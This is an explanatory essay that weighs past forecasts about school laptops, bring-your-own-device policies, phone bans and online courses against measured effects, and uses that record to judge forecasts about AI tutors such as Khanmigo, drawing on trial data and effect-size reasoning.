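# What evidence on school laptops and phones implies for predicting AI's effects in classrooms

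## What the forecasts were and how they can be checked

Since about 2000, schools in many countries have changed their policies on personal digital devices more than once. Some gave every student a laptop, some let students bring devices from home, and many have since restricted phones. Each time, supporters and critics predicted how the change would affect learning, and researchers have now measured the effects of most of these policies, a few of them over ten years or more. Chatbots that can tutor students, and can also write their essays, have prompted new predictions. Checking the earlier predictions against the measured effects can help us judge how far to trust the new ones.

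A one-to-one program gives every student a personal laptop or tablet for schoolwork, often with permission to take it home. Maine began giving laptops to its seventh-graders in 2002, and Michigan started a program called Freedom to Learn the same year. Texas began a pilot in 2004, and its evaluators compared 22 middle schools that had laptops with 22 that did not. The Abell Foundation's *One-to-One Computing in Public Schools* (2008), a review of these programs, lists their usual aims as higher achievement, more active classrooms, a narrower gap between students with and without computers at home, and a more competitive regional workforce. The best-known effort outside the United States was One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte, formerly of MIT's Media Lab, started in 2005. Bulman and Fairlie's *Technology and Education* (2016) reports that it delivered more than two million computers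 to schools in Uruguay, Peru, Argentina, Mexico and Rwanda.

"Bring your own device", or BYOD, is the cheaper arrangement, in which the school lets students use the phones, tablets or laptops they already have. It caught on in the early 2010s, as smartphones became common among teenagers. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, dropped its ban on phones in school buildings in March 2015 and left the details to each school. Supporters hoped for roughly the benefits of a one-to-one program without having to buy the devices. BYOD is hard to evaluate because a school that merely permits devices may have no record of who brought one or what they did with it.

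A phone ban is any school rule that restricts students' phones. Some schools keep phones off the premises, some confiscate any phone a teacher sees or hears, and some hand out locking pouches. Supporters mainly hope that bans will improve attention in class and reduce cyberbullying. The GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), from the UNESCO team that monitors education policy worldwide, counted 60 education systems with national bans at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later. By March 2026 the same team had counted 114, or 58 percent of countries, according to The Hitavada's *Over half of countries have banned phones in schools*. Individual schools often acted before governments did. In England, 90 percent of a sample of 1,343 secondary schools already restricted phones in July 2022, as the University of Birmingham's *A global ban on smartphones in schools* notes.

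An AI tutor is a chatbot that runs on a large language model and is set up to help students learn, often by withholding answers. Older computer-assisted learning offered fixed exercises and hints. Khan Academy, a non-profit best known for online mathematics practice, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Google opened its general chatbot, Gemini, to school students of all ages in August 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). In November it began adding a tutoring mode, Guided Learning, to every Google Classroom worldwide. Guided Learning asks step-by-step questions where an ordinary chatbot would give the answer (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). It will be the default chatbot in Classroom, a change that Meltzer (2026), in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises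 changes*, links to growing opposition from parents and educators. Some people forecast a personal tutor for every child, and others a generation that stops doing its own work. Evidence is arriving quickly but is still thin. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 studies that can separate cause from coincidence, up from 20 in March. Only five of the newly added studies of student-facing tools took place in US schools.

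### Forecasts, promises, sales claims and targets

A forecast, as used here, is a claim about a future outcome that is definite enough to check later. It must specify an outcome, a size, a population and a date, as in "AI tutors will raise the average mathematics score of all seventh-graders in Ohio by 0.10 standard deviations by spring 2028" (the unit is explained below). Leaving out any of these makes the claim harder to check. Without a population, a defender can count only the students who used the tool most. Without a date, a defender can always respond to a bad result by saying it will take longer, and without a size, any small increase counts as success.

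Much of the public talk about school technology is too vague to check. In a 2023 TED talk, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" (quoted in *Lessons from Khanmigo*, 2026). He gave no date and no outcome that a researcher could measure. Khan has since written, in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, that the first version of Khanmigo did not change learning as much as many had hoped, but his 2023 prediction included no figure to compare that result with.

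Sales claims usually include a number that applies to a convenient group of students. The supplier of one AI reading tutor said that students would improve if they used it for at least 30 minutes a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The claim may be true and still be of little use to a school, because it doesn't include how many students will use the tutor that much.

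Adoption targets concern equipment, not learning. *Virtually No Effect?* (Falck, Mang and Woessmann, 2015) mentions a European Union initiative that aimed to equip every school with information technology by 2020. Anyone can check whether such a target was met, but a government can meet it without any student learning more.

The statements closest to real forecasts are often pessimistic. Mark Warschauer of the University of California, Irvine, whose team had studied ten laptop schools, wrote in *Going One-to-One* (ASCD, December 2005), a magazine article for educators, that laptop programs were unlikely to raise test scores or close achievement gaps. Steven Ross, who evaluated Michigan's program, told the Abell Foundation that his team was "not necessarily expecting noticeable achievement gains" on the state test. Both named an outcome, a rough size and a population. Both also hedged their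 forecasts. Warschauer noted that new technology takes years to have its full impact, and Ross thought the test might not be sensitive enough to detect what students were learning. These cautious predictions get less attention than the famous wrong ones, which are a biased sample of the forecasts made.

### Effect sizes and study designs

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the average score of the group with the program minus the average of the comparison group, divided by the SD. Suppose the comparison group averages 500 on a test with an SD of 100, and students in a laptop program average 510. The effect is 10 / 100 = 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of the comparison group score below 510, so the program has moved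 a middle-ranked student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *Reporting*, a training module from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, gives the example of a 0.4 SD effect, which moves a middle-ranked student to the 66th percentile.

Whether 0.10 SD is a lot depends on what else schools could do. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) found a median effect of 0.10 SD on standardized test scores across 747 randomized trials of education programs. He proposes treating effects under 0.05 SD as small and those of 0.20 SD or more as large. Smaller trials tended to find larger effects, with a median of 0.24 SD in trials with 100 students or fewer and 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000.

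These figures are a useful corrective to the most quoted number in tutoring, the "two sigma" (2 SD) gain that Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984, which would lift an average student to about the 98th percentile. Bloom's doctoral students taught probability or cartography for three or four weeks and then tested pupils on that same material. Kraft points out that several more recent studies, which used standardized mathematics tests to measure the effects of daily tutoring over a whole school year, found effects 8 to 20 times smaller. If someone expects an AI tutor to be half as effective as a human one, their forecast will depend heavily on which of these numbers they halve.

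The most reliable way to measure a program's effect is a randomized trial, which assigns students, classes or schools to the program at random. Random assignment tends to spread motivated students, good teachers and attentive parents evenly across both groups, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the program. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports such a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly assigned students practiced on Khan Academy with the tutor during their existing remedial math sessions.

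The trial produced two estimates, and the difference between them matters for nearly every forecast. The intent-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned to the program whether or not they used it, was a gain of about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. For a student who took part actively for a full year, the implied gain was 0.14 SD. Khan Academy, writing about the trial, called the 0.14 "a genuinely strong" result, and it is the relevant figure for a family whose child will practice all year. A district that buys the software for everybody should expect the smaller gain, because students who barely use it lower the average.

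Estimates for users alone are even less reliable when access to the software wasn't randomly assigned. Khan Academy's own researchers studied 99 districts and found a gain of 0.26 SD among students who used the site as recommended. Those students were 4.7 percent of the total, according to Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, and students who practice every week probably differ from their classmates in other ways too. Even if the software caused the whole gain and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain over all students would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.012 SD.

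Governments seldom assign phone bans or statewide laptop programs by lottery, so researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. In the What Works Clearinghouse's example, one group starts 0.05 SD ahead of the other and finishes 0.20 ahead, so the estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The subtraction removes any fixed advantage but not a difference in trends. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed at 0.05 without the policy, which the Clearinghouse itself considers unlikely. If schools ban phones because behavior is getting worse, for example, the bans may appear to have caused a decline that was already under way. Researchers with several years of earlier scores can at least check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the policy.

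### The average effect as a sum

All four policies fit one piece of bookkeeping:

average effect = (share of students who use the tool × hours of use × gain per hour) − what the displaced activity would have taught

The hours are the average per user, the gain per hour is in standard deviations (SD), and the last term is an average over all students. Displacement means whatever students stop doing when the technology arrives, or start doing when a school removes it.

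In an invented example, half the students use a tool for 20 hours over the year, and each hour teaches them 0.005 SD. If they would otherwise have learned nothing in those hours, the average effect across all students is 0.5 × 20 × 0.005 = 0.05 SD. If the tool replaces worksheets that taught 0.003 SD an hour, the lost learning is 0.5 × 20 × 0.003 = 0.03 SD, and the average effect falls to 0.02 SD. If it replaces a good teacher's lessons at 0.006 SD an hour, the average effect is −0.01 SD, even though every user learned something from the tool. Because the share of students, the hours and the effect per hour are multiplied together, someone who overestimates each by a factor of two overestimates the product by a factor of eight.

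The reasoning behind the last term comes from economists. Bulman and Fairlie model a school with a fixed budget and fixed teaching hours, where time at the computer replaces other teaching. They point out that much of the research tests technology provided with additional money or class time, which leaves out most of the displacement and so favors positive results. Falck and colleagues looked for displacement directly in international test data from 2011, comparing the same students' results in mathematics and science, where their teachers used computers differently. In eighth-grade science, daily use of computers to look up information was associated with scores 0.10 to 0.13 SD higher than no such use, and daily use to practice skills with scores 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower. When the two are averaged, computers appear to have no effect. Teachers chose how to use the computers, so this is weaker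 evidence than random assignment would give, but it is a good reason not to read an average effect of zero as "no effect on anyone".

For a phone ban, the calculation is reversed. The effect is the value of whatever students do with the freed time, minus the value of anything useful they were doing on the phone. The calculation also applies to cheating with a chatbot, where the student gains close to nothing per hour and the displaced activity is the homework.

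The sum is true by definition, but its terms are not independent. Gain per hour probably falls as hours rise, and keen students may be both the heaviest users and the fastest learners. A gain per hour measured in one setting also may not hold in another. Kraft cites a US government fund that backed 67 education programs because each had already shown good results; 12 of them produced significant positive effects at larger scale.

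Splitting the share of users into those who get the technology and those among them who use it, and adding the starting point from which a forecaster reckons, gives five places where a forecast can go wrong, in either direction:

1. Spread: more or fewer students get the technology, or come under the rule, than the forecaster assumed.
2. Use: students who have the technology spend more or less time on it than expected.
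3. Transfer: the gain measured in a trial changes when a whole school system adopts the program.
4. Displacement: the activity that the technology pushes out, or that its removal brings back, teaches more or less than the forecaster supposed.
5. Baseline: the forecaster has the starting point wrong, for example how much students cheated before chatbots or how much a typical program achieves.

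## How many students would get the technology, and how many did

Most of the definite numbers that people have offered about school technology are adoption forecasts, which predict how many people will have a technology by a certain date. These forecasts cover only one factor in the average effect, the share of students who use the technology. Doubling the number of users doubles the average gain if a tool teaches 0.002 SD an hour more than the work it replaces, and doubles the average loss if it teaches 0.002 SD an hour less. Wider adoption makes the average effect larger but can't change its direction, so a forecaster may be badly wrong about adoption and right about what a device does for the child who has one, or the other way round.

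### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, made unusually specific adoption forecasts. At a software conference in 2006, he said the organization hoped to ship 7 to 10 million laptops in 2007 and 100 million in 2008, for $100 each, and he predicted a price of $50 by 2010, the German trade paper Computerwoche reported. The same year, he told a meeting of educators to expect 5 to 10 million in 2007 and 50 to 150 million in 2008, according to McLester's *News and Trends*. Shipping 100 million machines would have doubled the world's yearly output of laptops, according to Zuckerman's *Child's Play*. When the World Bank asked Negroponte whether he had done any studies, he said he hadn't and that there was "no time for pilots".

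Quanta, the manufacturer, began production only in December 2007 and had made 370,500 laptops by the third quarter of 2008, according to *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2009 review of the project in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In OLPC News' *How Many XO-1 Laptops Will OLPC Ship in 2007?* (2007), a blogger who followed the project called Negroponte's numbers a fantasy and offered lower ones, which also proved too high.

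| Year | Negroponte, 2006 | Negroponte, March 2007 | Skeptical blogger, late 2007 | Laptops made (running total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5–10 million | 3–5 million | under 0.5 million | production began in December |
| 2008 | 50–150 million | 50–150 million | 3–5 million | 370,500 by the third quarter |

The blogger's guess for 2007 was safe, but the guess for 2008 was larger than the number of laptops One Laptop per Child ever made. Morgan Ames, who wrote a history of the project, told Young (2019), in *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?*, that the total was just under 3 million. That is about 2 percent of the 150 million that Negroponte had once thought possible in a single year.

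The total may be lower than 3 million. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) gives 902,000 laptops for Peru and 585,000 for Uruguay, the two largest buyers. Ames says those two countries took almost three-quarters of all the machines, which would make the total about 2 million. OLPC News' *1 Million XOs Missing in Action, Lack of Measurements to Blame* also questions One Laptop per Child's own count, including its 900,000 for Peru. If the total was 2 to 3 million, the top of the forecast range was 50 to 75 times too high.

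Much of the error in the forecasts came from counting promises as orders. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each committed early on to buy a million laptops, but all three commitments fell through. By 2009 the price had risen to $199, not including teacher training and repairs, and Nigeria dropped its former president's pledge partly because of the cost. Libyan officials wanted Windows and local support, and chose a rival laptop from Intel, which added donated machines and teacher training. The 2009 review concluded that such commitments are "as binding as a politician's campaign promises". Ames told Jenkins (2019), in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, that many African governments had no budget for the project. Rwanda, which bought about 250,000 laptops, was the only African country to go beyond a pilot.

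Negroponte was less wrong about cheap school laptops in general than about his own. By 2012 Intel had shipped more than 7 million low-cost computers for education, according to MPR News' *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (2012). Cueto and colleagues cite a count of nearly 10 million laptops that 20 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean gave to public school students between 2006 and 2012, though that is still far fewer than 50 million in one year. Competition from One Laptop per Child helped push the computer industry to make small, cheap machines, which then took customers from One Laptop per Child.

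In Uruguay, by contrast, the government gave a laptop to every child in its public primary schools. Peru came closer to that than most countries, and in the rural schools that Cueto and colleagues followed for a decade, laptops went from none to one per student, but achievement did not improve. The forecast of how widely laptops would spread was right in those schools, but a government could not have used it to predict test scores.

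### Laptops in US schools

The United States, which Negroponte did not consider a target market, ended up much closer to one laptop per child than most of the countries he had in mind. Getting there took longer than the early growth suggested. Tech & Learning's *America's Digital Schools 2006* summarizes a survey funded by two education publishers, Pearson and Discovery Education. In that survey, about 4 percent of school districts had started one-to-one programs in 2003, and by 2006 more than 24 percent were moving to them.

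Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to numbers like these. The curve rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. On this curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year. Here the ratio went from 4/96 to 24/76 in three years, so it nearly doubled each year. If that growth had continued, 88 percent of districts would have had programs by about 2011.

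Schools were about ten years behind that curve. In 2019–20, 45 percent of schools had a computer for each student and another 37 percent had one for each student in some grades or classrooms, according to federal figures reported by the California broadcaster KEYT. *Elementary and Secondary Education*, from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reports that 23 percent of public schools gave every student a device to take home before the pandemic closed school buildings, and that 96 percent were supplying devices to students who needed them by the start of the 2021–22 school year. In 2024–25, 88 percent of public schools had a one-to-one program, according to NCES's *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic Performance* (2025).

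The 88 percent figure depends on the definition of one-to-one. The 2006 survey counted a program as one-to-one only if students could use the device at home as well as in class. In the NCES survey, 46 percent of schools with programs, and 80 percent of high schools with programs, let students take devices home on school days and weekends. By the 2006 definition, the figure for 2024–25 would be roughly 0.88 × 0.46, or 40 percent of schools.

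Schools were able to afford the technology, though some people had doubted it. According to *Why schools keep losing the technology bet* (Piper, 2026), cost was the only real objection raised in early news coverage of laptop programs. Optimists were right that the technology would eventually spread, but they also expected it to improve results. Piper notes that American students now do worse in reading and mathematics than in 2015 and no better than in 2005. National averages can't isolate the effect of laptops, since the pandemic and much else happened in the same years, but they don't show the rise that many people expected.

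### Bring your own device

The most prominent forecasts about BYOD appeared in the Horizon reports. The New Media Consortium, an education-technology association, published them after a panel of experts voted on which technologies schools would adopt soon. The 2014 panel put BYOD one year or less from mainstream use (infoDOCKET, *Info Technology Forecast*, 2014), and the 2015 panel made the same forecast (New Media Consortium, *NMC Horizon Report*, 2015). The 2016 list no longer included BYOD (New Media Consortium, *The NMC/CoSN Horizon Report*, 2016).

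It is hard to say whether the panels were right, because they set no threshold for "mainstream". The omission of BYOD in 2016 doesn't settle this. The 2015 report explains that panels sometimes drop a technology because they think schools already use it widely, and sometimes because they think it is too far off. The adoption figures in the 2015 report are also weak evidence. In one survey, 81 percent of respondents either had a BYOD policy or were planning one, a figure that combines existing policies with plans. In Ontario, 58 percent of schools reported that students were using their own devices, but this doesn't show how many students did so or how often.

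The promises about learning were large and vague. According to the 2015 report, BYOD had "profound implications" for schools because it would create the conditions for student-centered learning and turn teachers from lecturers into facilitators. Students would also work faster on devices they already knew, and schools would save money. The evidence was adoption surveys and examples, such as a Spanish class in which students researched topics of their choice on their phones. The BYOD chapter contains no test results or predictions of them.

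The report also presents New York City's decision to lift its phone ban in March 2015 as part of this movement. The city's own reasons were mostly different. Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted parents to be able to reach their children. He also objected that the ban weighed most on students at schools with metal detectors, often in poorer neighborhoods, where many students paid a nearby shop or van to hold their phones each day. Neither reason was a prediction about learning, so later test scores can't show whether the mayor was right. Since September 2025, New York State has required public schools to keep students off their smartphones for the whole school day, although students may still use school-provided laptops and tablets for lessons.

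The rest of the country moved the same way. NCES found that in December 2024, 77 percent of US public schools barred students from using phones in any class, 12 percent left the decision to teachers and 5 percent allowed phones in all classes. Among high schools, only 55 percent barred phones in every class. By then, schools were supplying laptops themselves, which removed the main practical argument for letting students use their own phones. The effect of phone restrictions on learning is a separate question from the effect of BYOD.

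That earlier question has had few good answers. Studies of BYOD mostly record what teachers and students thought of it, and evaluations that compare test scores with and without the policy are rare. The best evidence on simply permitting devices comes from a college. In *The Impact of Computer Usage on Academic Performance* (2017), the economists Susan Payne Carter, Kyle Greenberg and Michael Walker reported a randomized trial in an introductory economics course at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They assigned classrooms by lot to one of three rules:

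- students could use laptops and tablets freely;
- students could use only tablets, which had to lie flat on the desk where the instructor could see them;
- students could use no computers at all.

All the students took the same final exam. Those in classrooms that allowed devices scored 0.18 SD lower on average than those in classrooms that did not, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile. The loss was about as large in classrooms where tablets had to stay flat so the instructor could see the screens.

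This is an intent-to-treat effect, which is the right number for someone deciding on a rule. The trial can't separate the possible causes, such as distraction, worse notes, or changes in how instructors taught. Supporters of BYOD could fairly object that instructors had not redesigned the course around the devices, which they described as the whole point of BYOD. On the other hand, West Point has small classes, and cadets' grades affect which army jobs they get, so these students had unusually strong reasons to pay attention. Ordinary teenagers with phones might do worse. For a school that permits devices without changing its lessons, the trial is a reason to expect a loss.

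### Online courses

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor known for his theory of disruptive innovation, wrote *Disrupting Class* (2008) with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson. The book predicted that half of all US high school courses would be online by 2019. Piper recounts that they expected these courses to cost about a third as much and produce better results.

They reached the date by extending an S-curve from early enrollment growth. Other estimates from the time gave a similar result. The 2006 survey of school districts estimated that 2.3 percent of students were taking core courses online and projected 7.4 percent for 2011. An S-curve through those two points reaches 50 percent in about 2021.

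Schools were nowhere near teaching half of all courses online by 2019. As late as 2016, the Horizon panel still listed online learning among the technologies about a year from general use. The forecast had also become looser as others repeated it. The 2015 Horizon report describes a paper by The New Teacher Project, a non-profit, that relied on a prediction that half of high school *students* would learn online "in some form" by 2019. A student who took a single online unit would count toward that target, while the original forecast required half of all courses.

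The method's weak point is that it has to assume where the S-curve levels off. Christensen and his co-authors assumed a ceiling close to 100 percent of courses. Online courses grew first where schools had no alternative, such as in advanced subjects that a small school couldn't staff, or for students who had failed a class and needed the credit. If that kind of demand made up most of the market, the curve would flatten at a few percent. Early growth looks almost the same in both cases, so no one could tell from the data available in 2008 which ceiling was right.

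In the spring of 2020, school closures put most American courses online within weeks. A forecast of 2020 instead of 2019 would have been right for a few months, though not because of the cost or quality of online courses. Schools returned to classroom teaching when their buildings reopened.

### How fast AI has spread

The 2016 Horizon panel predicted that artificial intelligence would reach mainstream use in schools four to five years later, in 2020 or 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and schools took it up quickly, so the prediction was only a couple of years early. The predictions for wearable technology were less accurate. The 2014 panel put it four to five years away, and the 2016 panel gave the same estimate.

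In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 73 percent of US public schools told NCES that at least a few of their teachers used AI for tasks such as planning lessons, grading or administration. The Pew Research Center found that 26 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by the fall of 2024, twice the share of a year earlier. In 2025, the RAND Corporation estimated that 54 percent of students and 53 percent of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for school, both up more than 15 percentage points in one to two years.

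One-to-one programs took more than 15 years to go from 4 percent of districts to 45 percent of schools. AI spread faster partly because schools and students had to buy little. Chatbots run on the laptops that schools handed out during the pandemic and on the phones that students already own, and a school that uses Google's software can now turn on Gemini for all its students without buying devices. Many students began using a chatbot before their school had a policy on it. In December 2024, only 31 percent of public school leaders reported a written policy on students' use of AI.

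These figures, however, measure much more limited adoption than a one-to-one program. A school counts toward the 73 percent if three teachers draft letters to parents with a chatbot. A student who asked one question all year may count the same as one who gets help every evening. The surveys don't record hours of use or whether the student would otherwise have done the work alone, asked a teacher or skipped it.

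School leaders seem to distinguish the uptake of AI from its effect on learning. In the NCES survey, 72 percent agreed that building AI into teaching would make life easier for teachers, while 38 percent agreed that it would lead to better outcomes for students.

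## Whether students who have the technology use it

Many forecasters treat access as use. They take the gain that regular users made and apply it to everyone who will have the tool.

An average effect of zero on test scores can mean that students didn't use a tool or that they used it and learned nothing. If they are ignoring a good tool, it makes sense for a school to set aside time for it or pay someone to sit with them, but extra time with a tool that doesn't teach only makes matters worse.

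Sometimes the result rules out low use as the explanation. In the fall of 2025, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant made students less engaged and lowered their grades, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Grades would be unlikely to fall if students had not used the assistant. But when the average effect is close to zero, researchers need records of what students did.

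### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child took its theory of learning from Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who argued that children learn best by making things, especially with computers. The laptops sent to Peru came with three programming environments, a word processor, puzzles, music software and about 200 e-books. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (2025), the project aimed to improve educational outcomes for low-income primary students around the world. That aim is too vague to be a forecast, but if the project had achieved it, children with laptops should have scored higher on tests or stayed in school longer, and researchers could look for both.

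Peru's government chose many of the first schools to get laptops by lottery, which made a randomized trial possible. Cueto and colleagues followed 531 small rural schools for ten years. In 296 of them, almost every student had a laptop by the end of 2009. The other 235 had almost none until 2011, and still had only 0.4 per student in 2019. An earlier evaluation of other schools from the same lottery had found no effect on achievement after 15 months, which may have been too soon to see one. The Inter-American Development Bank gave two reasons for the longer study. Teachers might need years to learn to teach with laptops, and children who got used to computers early might benefit later on.

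The longer study found no such gains. Peru tested its second-graders in mathematics and reading every year from 2009 to 2016, and the laptop schools did not pull ahead over time. Across all eight years, Cueto and colleagues could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a gain larger than 0.05 SD in mathematics or 0.03 SD in reading. Even the largest gain that fits the data is therefore about at Kraft's cutoff for a small effect. Second-graders had spent only about two years with the laptops, so this comparison mostly tests whether schools got better with experience. To study children who had grown up with the program, the researchers traced students to their eighth-grade exams. The differences were 0.03 SD in mathematics and −0.01 SD in reading, neither distinguishable from zero.

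The findings on finishing school changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of the 2024 draft reported that students from laptop schools were less likely to complete primary and secondary school on time, by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The draft urged caution because testing many outcomes produces some significant results by chance, and neither gap remained significant after the usual correction for this. In the version that the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2025, Cueto and colleagues report no significant effects on primary or secondary completion, or on university enrollment. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) summarize that version in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, where they put the gap in on-time primary completion at 2.1 points and call it too imprecise to rule out zero. One negative result appears in both versions: the share of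 students who moved up a grade each year was about 1 point lower in laptop schools than in the other schools, where it was 87 percent.

When the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013, teachers in comparison schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in laptop schools reported only 0.8 hours more. Teachers in the program were supposed to get 40 hours of training, but only about 63 percent reported any training with the laptops, against 28 percent in comparison schools, and their digital skills were no better than those of comparison teachers. Children used the laptops more at home, often for entertainment. Their skill at operating that particular laptop improved by about 0.4 SD. The benefit for using ordinary computers was smaller and uncertain, and there was no benefit for using the internet or for reasoning and memory.

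Cueto and colleagues think limited classroom use helps explain why scores didn't rise. That is probably right, but a rough calculation suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Teachers in laptop schools used computers in reading lessons for 0.4 hours a week more than other teachers, or about 29 extra hours over two school years of 36 weeks. If the gain in reading was at most 0.03 SD, each extra hour added at most about 0.001 SD more than whatever the class would otherwise have done. An hour of mathematics practice on Khan Academy in the United States adds nearly five times as much, by an estimate described below. The hours are teachers' own reports from a single year, so the calculation could be well off. Still, it suggests that Peru's forecasters made two mistakes. Schools used the laptops less than the forecasters assumed, and lessons with laptops were not much better than the ones they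 replaced.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Sal Khan's 2023 prediction about AI tutors did not address whether students would use them. He told his TED audience that the great transformation would come from "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". He also suggested that AI could eventually turn an average student into an outstanding one, and cited Bloom's 1984 result on human tutoring, according to Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. By then, OpenAI had already given Khan Academy early access to GPT-4, having approached Khan in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

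The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo is a good test of that prediction because the researchers removed most of the usual reasons for not using a tutor. Oreopoulos and Low ran it in daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students below grade level. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions on Khan Academy. It set exercises to match each student's latest test results, and Khanmigo was available beside every problem. The software was free to the students, and a teacher was in the room. The trial compares these grades with the others, which carried on as before. In 14 of the 18 schools, that already included some practice software, such as IXL or Zearn.

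Students in the chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, averaged over everyone the researchers followed, which is close to the amount the organization recommends. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the practice replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, when schools were slow to get started, and 0.08 SD in the second. The first-year gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and the trial was too small to show that the second year was really better.

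The larger figure of 0.14 SD estimates the effect on a student who stayed in the remedial sessions for the full year, whether or not that student ever wrote to Khanmigo. Students left the sessions when their scores improved enough, and about four in ten were out by the spring of 2026, but they still counted in the average effect of 0.084 SD. Students in the chosen grades spent about 61 percent of the second year in the sessions, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14. Khan Academy, which prefers this figure, stresses that the comparison grades had software of their own. That is a reasonable case for the practice sessions, but it isn't evidence about the tutor.

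Oreopoulos and Low could match each message from the second year to the exercise the student was working on. The records cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions. Of these students, 96 percent sent Khanmigo at least one message. After that, the median student wrote to it on a third of the days they practiced. The most obvious time to ask for help is after a mistake, and the median student wrote to Khanmigo then in 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. Students who did write after a mistake typically sent about three messages.

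| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or another minimal reply | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Messages that gave only an answer are hard to interpret because Khanmigo teaches by asking short questions. A student who types "12" may be doing what its designers intended, or may be guessing until the chat ends. Students asked a question or stated some reasoning in only about one message in seven.

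Estimates of how many students use a tutor depend heavily on what counts as use. The 96 percent figure includes students who clicked a prompt once. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 percent of students engage with Khanmigo across all the schools with access. It also reports more than 108 million interactions since 2023, which a forecaster who saw no other figure would take as a sign that the tutor had succeeded.

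### Practice or the tutor

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concluded from the trial that Khan Academy helped and that Khanmigo added nothing. Oreopoulos and Low conclude more cautiously that the gains came mainly from practice. They found that, among students who had the program, those who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also did slightly better, but not when compared with students who had mastered the same number of skills. If they credited the whole gain to the tutor, each weekly chat would have to raise scores by 0.04 SD, which is implausible for a conversation of about four student messages.

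They also compared the gain per hour with estimates for Khan Academy before it had an AI tutor, which Taryn Eames and colleagues, including Oreopoulos and Khan Academy researchers, published in 2026. Each hour of practice over the year was associated with an average gain of 0.0047 SD, or 0.0086 SD in classes that were good at turning practice into mastered skills. In Tennessee, with Khanmigo, the gain was 0.0072 SD per hour.

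The estimates without AI compare years when a teacher's classes practiced more with years when they practiced less, not classes chosen by lottery. If a school hired a mathematics coach in the same year that a teacher increased practice, the software's estimated effect would include the coach's. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* argues that this is unlikely, partly because teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy caused the changes. This is a sensible check, but a school can make other changes along with its policy on practice.

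Oreopoulos and Low report that the median American user of Khan Academy practices for only a few hours a year. If the estimate of 0.0047 SD per hour is taken at face value, three hours would be worth 0.014 SD, too little for a school to notice. Reaching 0.10 SD, the typical effect in Kraft's collection of trials, would take about 21 hours, or 35 minutes a week for a whole school year.

Students in the chosen grades practiced for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. At the rate for practice without AI, 0.0047 SD per hour, that predicts a gain of about 0.05 SD. The measured gain was 0.084 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. The remaining 0.03 SD could come from Khanmigo, from having a teacher supervise the practice, or from chance. Eames and colleagues also found smaller gains per hour for weaker students, like those in the Tennessee sessions, so the prediction of 0.05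 SD may be too high and the unexplained part larger. The result can be explained without Khanmigo, but the trial can't rule out that Khanmigo contributed to it.

Even a larger sample could not have isolated the tutor's effect, because the same lottery gave students Khan Academy's exercises, the automatic placement and the tutor all at once. That would have required a group of grades with Khan Academy but not Khanmigo. The tutor probably contributed little, because most students weren't talking to it, but the study doesn't show how it would affect a student who did.

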